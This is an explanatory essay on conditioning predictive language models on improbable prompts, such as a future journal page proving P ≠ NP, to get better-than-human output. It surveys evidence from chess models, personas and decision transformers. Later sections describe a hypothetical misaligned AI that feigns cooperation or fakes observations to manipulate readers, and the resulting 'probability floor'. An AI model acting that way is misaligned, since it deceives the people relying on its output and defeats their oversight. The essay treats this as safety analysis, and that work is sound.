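# Conditioning predictive models on improbable observations to get better-than-human output

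## What does it mean to condition a predictor on an observation?

Conditioning on improbable observations is a proposed way to get better work from a language model than people have yet produced. A language model learns to continue text, so someone who wants research from the future could write the opening of a paper from 2050 and have the model continue it. AI safety researchers discussed the idea in a group of forum posts in 2022, and Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed it at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They thought it was the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work from such models, but also that it could go fatally wrong, because the most likely source of an extraordinary document may be something other than a human researcher.

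P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts expect the answer to be no, which mathematicians write as P ≠ NP. A user who hopes a model will supply a proof could prompt it with the top of a journal's web page, dated 6 December 2027, one year ahead. The headline is about a complete proof that P ≠ NP. In a note, the editor reports that four specialists have read the proof and that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has accepted it. The prompt ends with the words "Theorem 1. P ≠ NP. Proof."

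Such a page is less far-fetched than it would have been a few years ago. AI-assisted work settled two similarly famous problems, the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, between September and November 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). P versus NP was still open on 24 November, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he was 96% confident that P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture the day before. Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP itself might come the next day or in a year.

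### Prompts as conditions

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives a probability for a whole continuation. A model trained only to assign such probabilities is a *predictor*. If it were perfect, its probability for a continuation would be the share of texts that go on that way, among all the texts that begin with the prompt:

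P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

The prompt works as a filter on texts. People can easily mistake it for an instruction because the chatbots most of them use have been further trained to follow instructions. A *base model* has been trained only to predict. Given the words "Prove that P ≠ NP", it may well produce the next question on an exam sheet, since those words occur on exam sheets, among other places. So to get a proof from a base model, the user writes the top of a journal page instead of simply asking for one.

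The *condition* is the text or other observation that the predictor has to take as given. The most common kind is a prompt, but further training, including some reinforcement learning, can also impose a condition.

### Hidden causes

Every text comes from somewhere: a person or a system wrote it, at some date, in some state of the world. These circumstances are the text's *hidden cause*. The page shows them only in part, but they affect what comes next, so a good predictor has to allow for them. The prediction is then a sum over all the hidden causes that might lie behind the prompt:

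P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(cause | prompt) × P(continuation | cause, prompt)

The first factor is how plausible a cause is given the prompt. The second is how likely the continuation would be if that cause were the true one.

For example, suppose a page begins "The bank was", and that such pages come from financial reports with probability 0.8 and from walking guides with probability 0.2. Suppose the next word is "steep" in 1 in 10,000 of the financial reports and 1 in 20 of the walking guides. The total probability of "steep" is then 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01008, and nearly all of it comes from the walking guides. Once "steep" is on the page, the predictor conditions on it too when predicting the following word, and the probability that the page is from a walking guide rises from 20% to over 99%.

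The formula is standard probability theory. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied it to language models to explain how GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, could learn tasks from examples in its prompt without having been trained to do so. For instance, after the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 would complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account, the hidden cause is a "concept" that a whole document shares, such as the pattern in biographies of giving a name and then a nationality. They proved that the right concept comes to dominate the sum as the number of examples grows, as long as each example provides more information about the concept than is lost to the prompt's unusual format. They also found that small networks trained on artificial data learned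 from examples in this way, and that the shared concepts in the training data were crucial to it.

### Inference backwards in time

Causes come before the texts they produce, so conditioning on a later event changes the probabilities of earlier ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it is almost certainly in the ground today. The condition rules out the worlds with no treasure to find, but tomorrow's digging doesn't cause the treasure to be there. A forum post, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), describes the result as a set of worlds that satisfy the condition, each weighted by how likely it was before conditioning.

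The same goes for the proof. A page from December 2027 is evidence about 2026. Perhaps the key idea was already in some neglected paper, or a company had already trained a system that could find it. The method is attractive because the page is also evidence about the months in between. In another of the 2023 paper's examples, the model is conditioned on an observation of a researcher starting a project, and the user asks for an observation from a year later. To predict that observation well, the model has to predict what the researcher did all year.

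What a predictor infers from an observation depends on the information it already has, and more information can lead to a more dramatic explanation. Suppose the condition is that Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about Hubinger might attribute the move to a wish to live near family. A better-informed predictor would have data showing that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, which would make that explanation less likely. An earthquake would then become a serious candidate, because even an excellent predictor could not have predicted one.

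### What the camera records

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts the output of a camera. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data. People write things, websites publish some of them, one program collects and filters the pages, and another splits them into tokens. The model predicts the tokens this process produces.

The comparison comes from a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show of a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens, and the camera would still show a diamond. Even a perfect prediction of the picture therefore doesn't establish whether the diamond is still there.

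Conditions have the same limit, because a user can give the predictor only observations, not facts. The prompt about P ≠ NP can include a note in which an editor states that the proof is correct, but this doesn't make the proof's correctness a premise. The same note could also appear if four careless referees had missed an error, or if somebody had made up the page.

In a discussion with readers of *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) said that a predictor could be conditioned on physical newspapers reporting that a laboratory has solved AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), but not on the laboratory having solved it. There is no way to put the second condition into practice. One reader pointed out that the newspaper condition also includes worlds where the laboratory is mistaken, and Jermyn agreed.

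The stated source and date of a page are observations too. Typing "New York Times" above an article is weak evidence that the newspaper published it, since anyone can type that. Training data that recorded each page's web address would allow a stronger condition, although somebody could fake or mislabel the address as well. A language model is not trained on texts in chronological order, so it has to estimate when a text was written. "6 December 2027" at the top of the page is evidence of the date, but the rest of the page may outweigh it. If all the training data is from 2026 or earlier, it is unclear whether the model can predict later years properly.

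If the model does produce a proof, the user can check it with Lean instead of relying on the editor's note. Most other subjects have no such check, including essays on economic policy and plans for making AI safe.

### The predictor and the predicted author

The *predicted author*, as distinct from the predictor, is the person or system whose writing the predictor is in effect continuing. A very strong predictor continuing a weak student's proof will include a weak student's mistakes, because that is the accurate prediction. For the same reason, it will continue a liar's letter with lies. The quality and honesty of the output therefore depend on the predicted author, within the limits of what the predictor can do.

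Jermyn illustrated this with a prompt that introduces "Alice", supposedly the world's best alignment researcher, followed by an interview with her. If the model's answers as Alice do well on a test of research tasks, several kinds of author could have written them. Alice may be what she claims to be, an AI with aims hostile to people that is playing along until it can act on them, or an overconfident person who got lucky. To make the lucky Alice less likely, Jermyn suggested adding evidence to the condition, such as her proofs of 132 theorems, which an incompetent author would be very unlikely to have. This doesn't help against the hostile AI, which can also prove theorems.

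Hubinger and colleagues think a capable predictor is unlikely to model only a text's author, since what people write depends heavily on what is going on around them. They expect it to model the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things in less detail.

### Detailed conditions and conditions that are hard to explain

Every long text is improbable. If each word of a 300-word page had one chance in ten of coming next, the page as a whole would have a probability of 10^-300, and it might still be a dull report about drains. Improbability of this sort does no harm. The probability of a cause given the prompt is proportional to two things multiplied together:

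P(cause | prompt) ∝ P(cause) × P(prompt | cause)

A detail that is equally improbable under every cause doesn't change the causes' relative probabilities, because it multiplies each cause's weight by the same small number. If the editor's note mentions that one referee lives in Ghent, the prompt becomes much less probable, but the detail gives the predictor almost no evidence about who wrote it. The nationality prompt that Xie and colleagues studied is another example. Biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is very improbable, but its purpose is obvious.

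Problems arise when all the ordinary causes are unlikely to produce the observed text. Human mathematicians working alone are unlikely to produce a complete, verified proof of P ≠ NP within a year. A prompt that describes one is easier to explain as the work of an AI company's system, a novelist, a hoaxer or someone testing the model, so conditioning on it shifts probability towards such authors.

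One prompt can be improbable in both ways. Jermyn proposed conditioning on a world where humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, spends 2% of GDP on alignment, continues both for 2,000 years and then produces a textbook on safe AI. Jermyn attributed this world's improbability to its detail, since nobody knows how to describe a probable world so specifically. That seems only half right, because the ban also contradicts a quarter of a century of recorded history. A predictor trained on those records has to account for the contradiction, which it can easily do by treating the text as fiction.

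### Do networks really do this?

The account so far describes an ideal predictor. Xie and colleagues assumed in their proof that the model matches its training data exactly, which no real model does. In their experiments, larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training data equally well, a result that fits the theory poorly. How training gives a model its concepts, and how a prompt picks out the right one, are still listed among the key challenges in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues treat the predictive picture as a possibility worth working out, and they list other things a language model might be, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb.

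Bereska and Gavves (2023) make a bolder claim in *Taming Simulators*, hypothesizing that a model trained hard enough on text prediction will simulate the processes that produced the text. A reader of Jermyn's post had already objected to this idea, pointing out that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds. The reader saw no reason for a language model to simulate 2,000 years of history to write a textbook. The model would not have enough compute to do so, and a rougher simulation would soon become unrealistic. If the prompt merely primes the model to write the textbook, the reader added, it is no safer than asking for the textbook outright.

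Jermyn conceded most of the first point, agreeing that "simulation" was a loose word. The claim was only that a model can predict observations *as if* from a simulation, with a good grasp of how people think and some basic facts about the physical world. As for asking the model outright, Jermyn replied that a model that predicts the next token is not guaranteed to answer truthfully. After the 2023 paper, a reader similarly doubted that networks infer hidden causes at all. One of its authors replied that the inference was a way of thinking about the model, and that the network need not contain anything like it.

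The objection defeats the literal picture, which the people it targets mostly gave up. The weaker claim is that a model's output probabilities come close to the sum over hidden causes, however the network computes them. Researchers can test this by changing the evidence about the author and seeing whether the continuation changes to match. There is good reason to expect this for ordinary prompts, because training penalises a model for every bad guess about who is writing. There is less reason to expect it for the P ≠ NP prompt. Almost nothing like that prompt occurs in the training data, so training has hardly corrected the model's mistakes there, and the continuation depends on how well what the model learned from ordinary pages carries over to a very unusual one.

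## Can such conditions produce work better than any in the training data?

This method, proposed in 2022, was meant to produce research that nobody had done yet. A predictor that only matched the work in its training data would have been of little use for that, so each of the proposed prompts adds something that today's researchers lack.

### What the 2022 prompts add

Jermyn's prompt, an interview with Alice, includes evidence of her skill. An early version lists 132 theorems, which make her look competent, but Jermyn concedes in *Conditioning Generative Models* that a list of problems people have already solved can't make her much better than the best of those people. In the next version, she has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and AI alignment. Because nobody has the solutions to put in the prompt, Jermyn instead wrote that three proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded researchers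 had confirmed them. Jermyn suggested starting the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs, so that the user could check them too.

In the scenario of the textbook from the year 4000, researchers have more time and better institutions, and none of them has to be a genius. Under the ban, chips with more than 10,000 transistors are controlled substances, and software that performs optimization gets the same scrutiny as aircraft software. After the textbook is published, people spend another century building proof checkers and verifying it. Jermyn recognised that even 2,000 years might not be enough, in which case the book would most likely come from confused researchers or an illegally built AI. As a check, the user could sample several textbooks from slightly different histories and compare them.

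A more modest proposal from the same summer requires inventing almost no history. The user asks the model to predict the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, as it will be in five years. The researchers posting there would be no smarter than today's, but a good prediction would save five years of waiting. The user could also condition on researchers having spent more of those years on the most important problems, or ask for a post about what they wish they had worked on instead.

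All of these proposals assume that the predictor stays accurate however strange the condition is. Experiments on real models can address the narrower question of how much the output improves when the condition states a higher standard.

### Ability that ordinary prompts leave unused

According to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, large language models already hold the information that makes up an alignment researcher, and the user only has to extract it. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is usually called *elicitation*.

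A model's ability might stay hidden because even a strong predictor reproduces a weak author's mistakes. According to the same post, conditioning ranks outcomes by likelihood, not optimality. If the prompt describes someone who wants a lot of paperclips, the likely continuation is that they go to a shop, not that they convert all available matter into paperclips. So to get an excellent proof, the user has to describe a page where an excellent proof is likely.

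Chess is a good place to test this, because players have ratings. A beginner may be rated below 1000 and a grandmaster is typically at 2500 or more. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie to predict people's moves in 91 million online games. Each game began with two tokens that encoded the players' ratings, so a user could later state any rating for Allie. The researchers tried several versions of Allie, and an older system, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Three of the versions performed as follows:

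| How Allie chose its moves | Rating stated for Allie | Performance against players rated about 1100 | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, using its predicted probabilities | Same as the opponent's | 1134 | 2136 |
| Always the likeliest move | 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Predictions plus a search through possible continuations | Same as the opponent's | 1196 | 2528 |

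In the first row, the network and the way it picks moves stay the same, and only the stated rating changes with the opponent. The network's performance rises by about 1,000 points. Anyone who had seen only its games against weak players would have badly underestimated how well it could play.

The row also shows a limit, since the stated rating rose by about 1,400 points. Strong players find many of their moves by calculating ahead. Allie without search must choose each move in one pass through the network, and it blundered in ways that strong players don't. Once the researchers added search, using more of it in positions where people tend to think longer, Allie matched opponents rated 2500. A header can select a stronger predicted author, but it doesn't provide the computation needed to play like one. The textbook prompt has the same problem on a much larger scale, because 2,000 years of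 research involve a great deal of thinking.

### When the stated level has no effect

Allie's header works because training paired each rating with play at that level. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a chess network that takes requests in plain English, an early version of which was trained without such pairs. Eight prompts asking for strong play gave ratings of 1765 to 1836, while eight asking for weak play gave 1778 to 1839. The network did respond to other requests. A prompt to castle queenside and attack with the pawns raised queenside castling from 10% to 39%. But every game in that stage of training came from players rated 2200 or higher, so no description had been paired with weak play, and the network had no examples from which to learn the difference between "strong" and "weak".

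Results for other chess models are consistent with this. *UniMaia* (2026) reports that its model's play changes smoothly with the stated rating. When that rating is far below the range in the training data, however, the model partly reverts to stronger play, probably because most of it is a frozen copy of a strong chess network. An older language model trained on chess games and commentary, described in *ChessGPT* (2023), played much the same whatever rating its prompt stated. Successes with general language models are easy to misread. The best prompts in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) called the model a chess grandmaster, but they also listed the legal moves, which alone could explain the improvement.

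*UniMaia* suggests that a model conditioned on a label outside the range in its training data may fall back on its default behavior instead of producing better work.

### How a predictor can outplay its teachers

In one experiment, a predictor surpassed everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small networks on online chess games from 2023, leaving out players above a rating ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included each game's moves and result but not the players' ratings. The researchers measured each network's strength over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program. The networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

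They did so only at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how a model uses its probabilities to choose an option. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it assigned to that option, and close to 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and that the rest divide equally among six different mistakes. An accurate predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do on average. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move almost every time. This works like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the other votes are split among different mistakes. If the other 60% had all made the same mistake, the predictor would have given that mistake a probability of 0.6, and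 lowering the temperature would have made its play worse.

Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1 if all its sources are equally likely to have produced any given example. Its average score then equals the average of its sources' scores. Their measurements also suggest that lowering the temperature helps most in a few critical positions. It raised one network's chance of winning by only about two percentage points in the average position, but by more than five in some.

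The network with the ceiling of 1500 didn't surpass the players whose games it was trained on. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the difference between a player rated 1500 and a stronger one isn't just random mistakes. In the common positions where the researchers could measure variety, the games below 1500 were also less varied than those below 1300 or 1000.

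None of this involved an improbable condition. It also produced no new ideas about chess, and the paper states that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. AI systems have since found proofs that no person had, so novelty is possible, but a vote is unlikely to produce it because the most common attempt at an open problem fails.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this averaging skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They trained GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on paragraphs by simulated experts about invented people and places. Denoising worked very well when the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature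 of 1.

In *skill selection*, experts write mostly about what they know, and the model predicts what whichever expert is likely to be writing would say. It can then be right about more topics than any one of them. In these tests it could reach high accuracy even though no expert knew more than a tenth of the facts. The gain comes from summing over hidden causes, here the possible writers, and it occurs only if the people most likely to write about a topic are also better at it.

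*Skill generalization* means combining pieces of knowledge when no single source has all of them. One expert might know which town a composer comes from, and another might know which country the town is in. If learning the separate facts and combining them is simpler for the network than memorising every combined answer, it can name the composer's country, although neither expert could.

Of the three, generalization is the most relevant to Alice. If the missing idea for a proof of P ≠ NP is split between two fields whose specialists never read each other's work, a predictor could in principle combine the halves. But these experiments involved only short steps, such as joining two facts about a composer, which is much easier than solving a famous problem.

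### Personas and source tags

Chatbot users often ask for a higher standard of work by opening with a *persona*, such as "You are an expert in mathematics". Tests of these personas have had mixed results. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tried twelve personas on six models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model without a persona correctly put the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice at 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

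The same personas improved scores for writing, extracting information and answering science and engineering questions, as judged by another AI model. Hu and colleagues attribute these gains to format and tone, and suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions but makes it worse at recalling facts. This is a problem for anyone hoping to get research this way, because the text looks more expert while its content gets less reliable. In subjects without a proof checker, readers may not notice the loss of reliability.

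Personas did better in a larger study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But adding irrelevant details to the persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Giving the persona more education or a closer match to the subject sometimes helped, but not consistently.

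Part of the disagreement may be due to length, since the expert personas in the larger study were single sentences and Hu and colleagues found that long personas did more harm than short ones. Results also depend on the subject. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), expert personas did better the narrower their field, and they beat having no persona in three of four groups of subjects, though overall performance fell somewhat.

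These are weak tests of the 2022 idea because all the models had further training after they were trained to predict text. Developers train chatbots to give good answers by default, so the word "expert" probably adds little. A base model has no such default, so the apparent source of a page should affect its output more.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this with web addresses. For the first 90% of training, they put the source website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document. For the last 10% they left it out, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on ten standard tests as one trained normally on 50% more data.

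The addresses then worked as prompts. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. Made-up addresses could also help. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable one for each of ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and the model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses raised an ordinary model's average only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

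That is the best evidence here for the 2022 idea in its mild form. A line that identifies only the source of a page, with no information about the answer, can make a predictor more accurate, even when the predictor has never seen that source. However, the average gain of half a point is small, and it depended on training that had made addresses informative. Training with source tags can also have a drawback. In the artificial-language experiments in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), models trained this way were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up with longer prompts. This is probably because a model that is given the source gets less practice at inferring it.

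### Asking for a score above the data

A *decision transformer* takes the requested standard as a number. It learns from recordings of, say, people or programs playing a video game. Each step of a recording includes the situation, the action and the *return*, the total score still to come. The network learns to predict the action from the situation and the return. To use it, someone enters a high return, and the network outputs the action that would usually go with it. Like the prompt about the proof, this conditions the network on a future observation, in this case a score.

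The same method works for text. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a model trained on replies labeled with tokens for their quality bands. After training, the model always received the token for the top band. This method requires training data that includes high-scoring conversations.

Within the range of the data, the requested score affects the score the network achieves. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced the method, the two were highly correlated, and on some tasks they matched almost perfectly. On a few Atari games, such as Seaquest, the network could also handle requests above the best score in its data, which the paper counts as evidence that the method can sometimes extrapolate.

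Such conditions are not guaranteed to produce work better than any in the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that conditioning on a return far above any in the data requires the network to extrapolate, and that training does not constrain what it does there. Two networks could fit the data equally well and respond to such a return in completely different ways.

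Putting a high score in the prompt doesn't make the network combine the good parts of different recordings. That ability has to come from how the network generalizes. Suppose one player starts a game brilliantly and finishes badly, and another does the reverse. The best game they could provide is the first player's opening followed by the second player's ending. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives an example in which a decision transformer can't be relied on to make such a combination, even though the game involves no chance and the data covers every possible action in every situation. The argument assumes that the network handles an unfamiliar game by mixing what it learned from familiar ones. A network that generalizes better might succeed, as GPT-2 did with its two-step facts.

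### Luck mistaken for skill

Even within the data, a high score can select the wrong behaviour. Suppose a player has two options. The safe one always pays 5. The gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10. Only the gamble ever pays 10, so a predictor conditioned on a return of 10 infers that the player gambled:

P(gamble | 10) = 1

It therefore gambles every time, and earns on average

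0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

Asking the network for 5 would have earned 5. More data wouldn't help, because its prediction is already correct: everyone who won 10 did gamble. But conditioning on 10 removed all the players who gambled and lost, and in the real world the network can't control whether its gamble wins.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this happens in practice. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, a decision transformer scored −0.02 in a gambling task much like this one, 0.80 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 0.57 at the number puzzle 2048. The paper also proved that an ideal network of this kind can reliably reach a target if and only if the target depends only on the player's own choices, so that conditioning on it doesn't change how the rest of the world behaves.

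Their remedy, which follows from the proof, is to sort the recordings into groups that differ in how the player behaves but not in luck, and to label each recording with its group's average return. In the example, every gamble is then labeled −8, including those that returned 10, and the best label is 5, for the safe option. With this change, the three scores rose to 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81.

Jermyn's "Confused Alice", an overconfident candidate who passes an interview test by luck, illustrates the same problem. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is able and passes with probability 0.9, while the others pass by luck with probability 0.01. Only about 8% of those who pass are able. If candidates have to pass two independent tests, the share rises to 89%, because the others would have to be lucky twice. A long record of solved problems therefore works better than one spectacular result. Like the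 averages that Paster and colleagues use, it is hard to explain by luck. But it works only if the predictor treats the record as real, and a list of 47 solved open problems may look more like fiction.

At first sight, a newer result seems to contradict the gambling example. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact conditioning on success can never lower the chance of success. The method starts from the model's ordinary behaviour and multiplies the probability of each action by how much that action improves the odds:

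new probability = old probability × (chance of success after the action / overall chance of success)

In the gambling example, success means getting 10. A player who picks each option half the time gets 10 in 5% of rounds. Conditioning doubles that to 10%, as the theorem allows, but lowers the average payment from −1.5 to −8. The conditioning worked as intended, but the user chose the wrong definition of success. Russo similarly warns that counting every score above some threshold as a success can speed up improvement while moving away from the real goal.

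For text, the danger depends on what counts as success. Russo notes that writing doesn't involve luck the way gambling does, because each token a model chooses becomes the next part of the text. A proof is valid every time someone writes out the same symbols, so conditioning on a valid proof selects good mathematics. But conditioning on a share tip that made its readers rich favours authors who recommend wild bets with great confidence. Research plans fall in between, because a plan that led to a famous discovery may have been a wise choice or a risky one that happened to succeed.

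### How much a higher standard can add

Russo's formula also shows what conditioning can do at its best. Suppose a model starts a proof with a sound strategy once in 1,000 attempts, that this strategy leads to a valid proof half the time, and that all its other strategies fail. Its chance of success is 1 in 2,000. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of the sound strategy by 1,000, which makes it certain. If the conditioning is also exact at every later step, the model always succeeds. Proofs that it rarely produced before become its normal output, and these could well be better than anything in the training data. But conditioning cannot make the model use a strategy that had a probability of zero to begin with.

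A prompt can't impose the condition that a proof is actually valid, because an editor's note calling it valid doesn't make it so. The user could come closer to this by generating many proofs and keeping only those that Lean accepts. This takes more attempts when success is rarer. The improvement comes from the checker and the extra computation, while the prompt only raises each attempt's chance of success.

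On this evidence, stating a higher standard is a good way to recover quality that a model has already learned to associate with the label. Allie gained about 1,000 rating points this way. The invented web addresses and most expert personas gained far less, and some personas made answers worse. Results better than the best training data are limited to isolated cases such as Seaquest, and no theory predicts when to expect another.

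The 2022 proposals therefore have quite different prospects. The forum in five years requires the model to imitate authors of a familiar kind, and most of the difficulty is in predicting what they will have learned. Alice and the textbook require work at a level that no label in the training data is attached to. The model may have the ability anyway, through the kind of generalization that Abreu and colleagues studied, but the prompt can't create it. The prompt also affects the output in other ways, because the model still has to infer an author who could plausibly have produced such a page.

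## What does a predictor infer from a nearly impossible condition?

Inferring who wrote an extraordinary page is much like judging extraordinary testimony. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an urn with 999 black balls and one white ball. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it is white. Although the witness is usually honest, the probability that this announcement is a lie is 999/1008, or just over 99%.

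The calculation is simplest in *odds*, the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other. Before the announcement, the odds of a lie are 1 to 9, or 1/9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

new odds of a lie = old odds of a lie × P(announcement | lie) / P(announcement | truth)

A lying witness announces white when the ball is black, which has probability 999/1000, and an honest witness does so only when the ball is white, which has probability 1/1000. The announcement is therefore 999 times as likely from a liar, which raises the odds of a lie from 1 to 9 to 111 to 1. That is a probability of 111/112, the same 99% as before.

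A predictor has the same problem when its prompt describes something that hardly ever happens. The vast majority of authors may be honest, but if honest people almost never write such a page, a rare kind of author who could easily write it becomes the better explanation.

### A hidden AI that can arrange anything

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) applies the rule to a case where the hidden cause is a misaligned AI rather than a lying witness. The AI already controls events in the world the text comes from, and it makes the page appear in order to influence whoever reads the model's output. The problem arises even if no such AI exists, as long as the predictor gives it some probability.

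They call a world *natural* if it contains no such AI. The *natural probability* of a condition, x, is how likely the condition would be to come about with no AI arranging or faking it. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the AI could anticipate whatever condition a user might choose, and would bring it about with a probability close to 1. The condition is then 1/x times as likely in a world with the AI as in a natural one:

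new odds of the AI = old odds of the AI × 1/x

To get a probability instead of odds, let n be the probability of a natural world before conditioning. Natural worlds that meet the condition have a total weight of n × x. Worlds with the AI have a weight of 1 − n, and all of them meet the condition. So the chance that the output comes from a natural world is

P(natural | condition) = nx / (nx + 1 − n)

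One condition that Hubinger and colleagues use is that someone publishes a full solution to the AI alignment problem within a year. A proof that P ≠ NP is now a weaker example, since an AI company might openly publish one by the end of 2027. Nobody knows what probabilities a real model would assign to these possibilities, so the figures below are only illustrative. They assume the model gives the hidden AI a probability of 1 in 10,000 before conditioning.

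| Natural probability of the condition | Chance that the AI is the source, if it always produces the condition | Chance that the AI is the source, if it produces the condition in 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 91% |

The middle column follows Lucassen and Hubinger's assumption. When the natural probability is 1 in 100, natural worlds have a weight of about 0.01 and worlds with the AI have a weight of 0.0001, so worlds with the AI make up about 1% of the total. When the natural probability is 1 in a million, the weight of the natural worlds drops to about 0.000001. Worlds with the AI still have a weight of 0.0001, so they make up about 99% of the total, because conditioning has removed nearly all the worlds without the AI.

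An informal version of this argument appeared earlier in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*. One reader wrote that futures which get little probability from the present world will tend to get more from other pasts, and that some of those pasts contain an AI that has taken over. Someone asked in reply why this should be likelier than people doing something odd. On Lucassen and Hubinger's assumption, the answer depends only on whether 1 − n is larger than nx. If the predictor assigns a lower probability to the AI than to the odd behaviour, people remain the better explanation.

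The assumption also implies that no condition can make the AI less probable than it was to begin with, since x is never greater than 1. For example, conditioning on news reports that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories makes it less likely that anyone builds a powerful AI afterwards, but not that one already exists, because an AI that can fake any observation can fake the news reports too.

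The prior probability also depends on the date of the page. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that an AI might already exist at the start or might arise during the period the model has to predict. In their example, a ten-year forecast might be fine, but a thousand-year forecast would probably include a misaligned AI at some point, even if the condition were quite ordinary.

### The probability floor

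The *probability floor* is the natural probability below which a hidden manipulative AI explains the condition better than people do. At the floor the two weights are equal, so nx = 1 − n, and the floor is

x = (1 − n) / n

With a prior of 1 in 10,000 for the AI, the floor is also about 1 in 10,000, as the second row of the table shows. Hubinger and colleagues define the floor more simply, as the probability that the model assigns to a malign superintelligent AI already existing. For small probabilities, the two definitions give nearly the same number.

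They thought this probability could be quite high by the time anyone had built a predictor this powerful, if only because the model would be uncertain about what other AI laboratories were doing. With a high prior, few unusual conditions stay above the floor. If the model gives the AI a probability of 1 in 10, the floor is 1 in 9, so the AI would more likely than not have produced even a condition with a natural probability of 10%. At a prior of one half, any condition that is less than certain falls below the floor.

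When a condition's natural probability is exactly at the floor, half its outputs come from the AI, which may be an unacceptable risk. To keep the AI's share to 1% when the prior is small, the natural probability has to be about a hundred times the floor.

A prompt can be very improbable even if none of its observations is very strange. If it combines three independent observations with natural probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, their joint probability is 1 in 10,000. The joint probability is higher when the observations tend to occur together. For example, a law that funds alignment research makes a larger number of alignment papers more likely, so the probability of seeing both is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

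The natural probability also has to count every natural way the page could come about. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model conditioned on an alignment solution appearing today could infer a world where alignment research is much further along than in this one, rather than the sudden breakthrough by today's researchers that a user may imagine. If such worlds are reasonably probable, they limit how improbable the condition can be, and so how strange an explanation it needs.

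### When the page is a fake

The calculation so far allows only two explanations. It leaves out the most common reason for an implausible page, which is that somebody made it up. Including that reason can completely change the answer.

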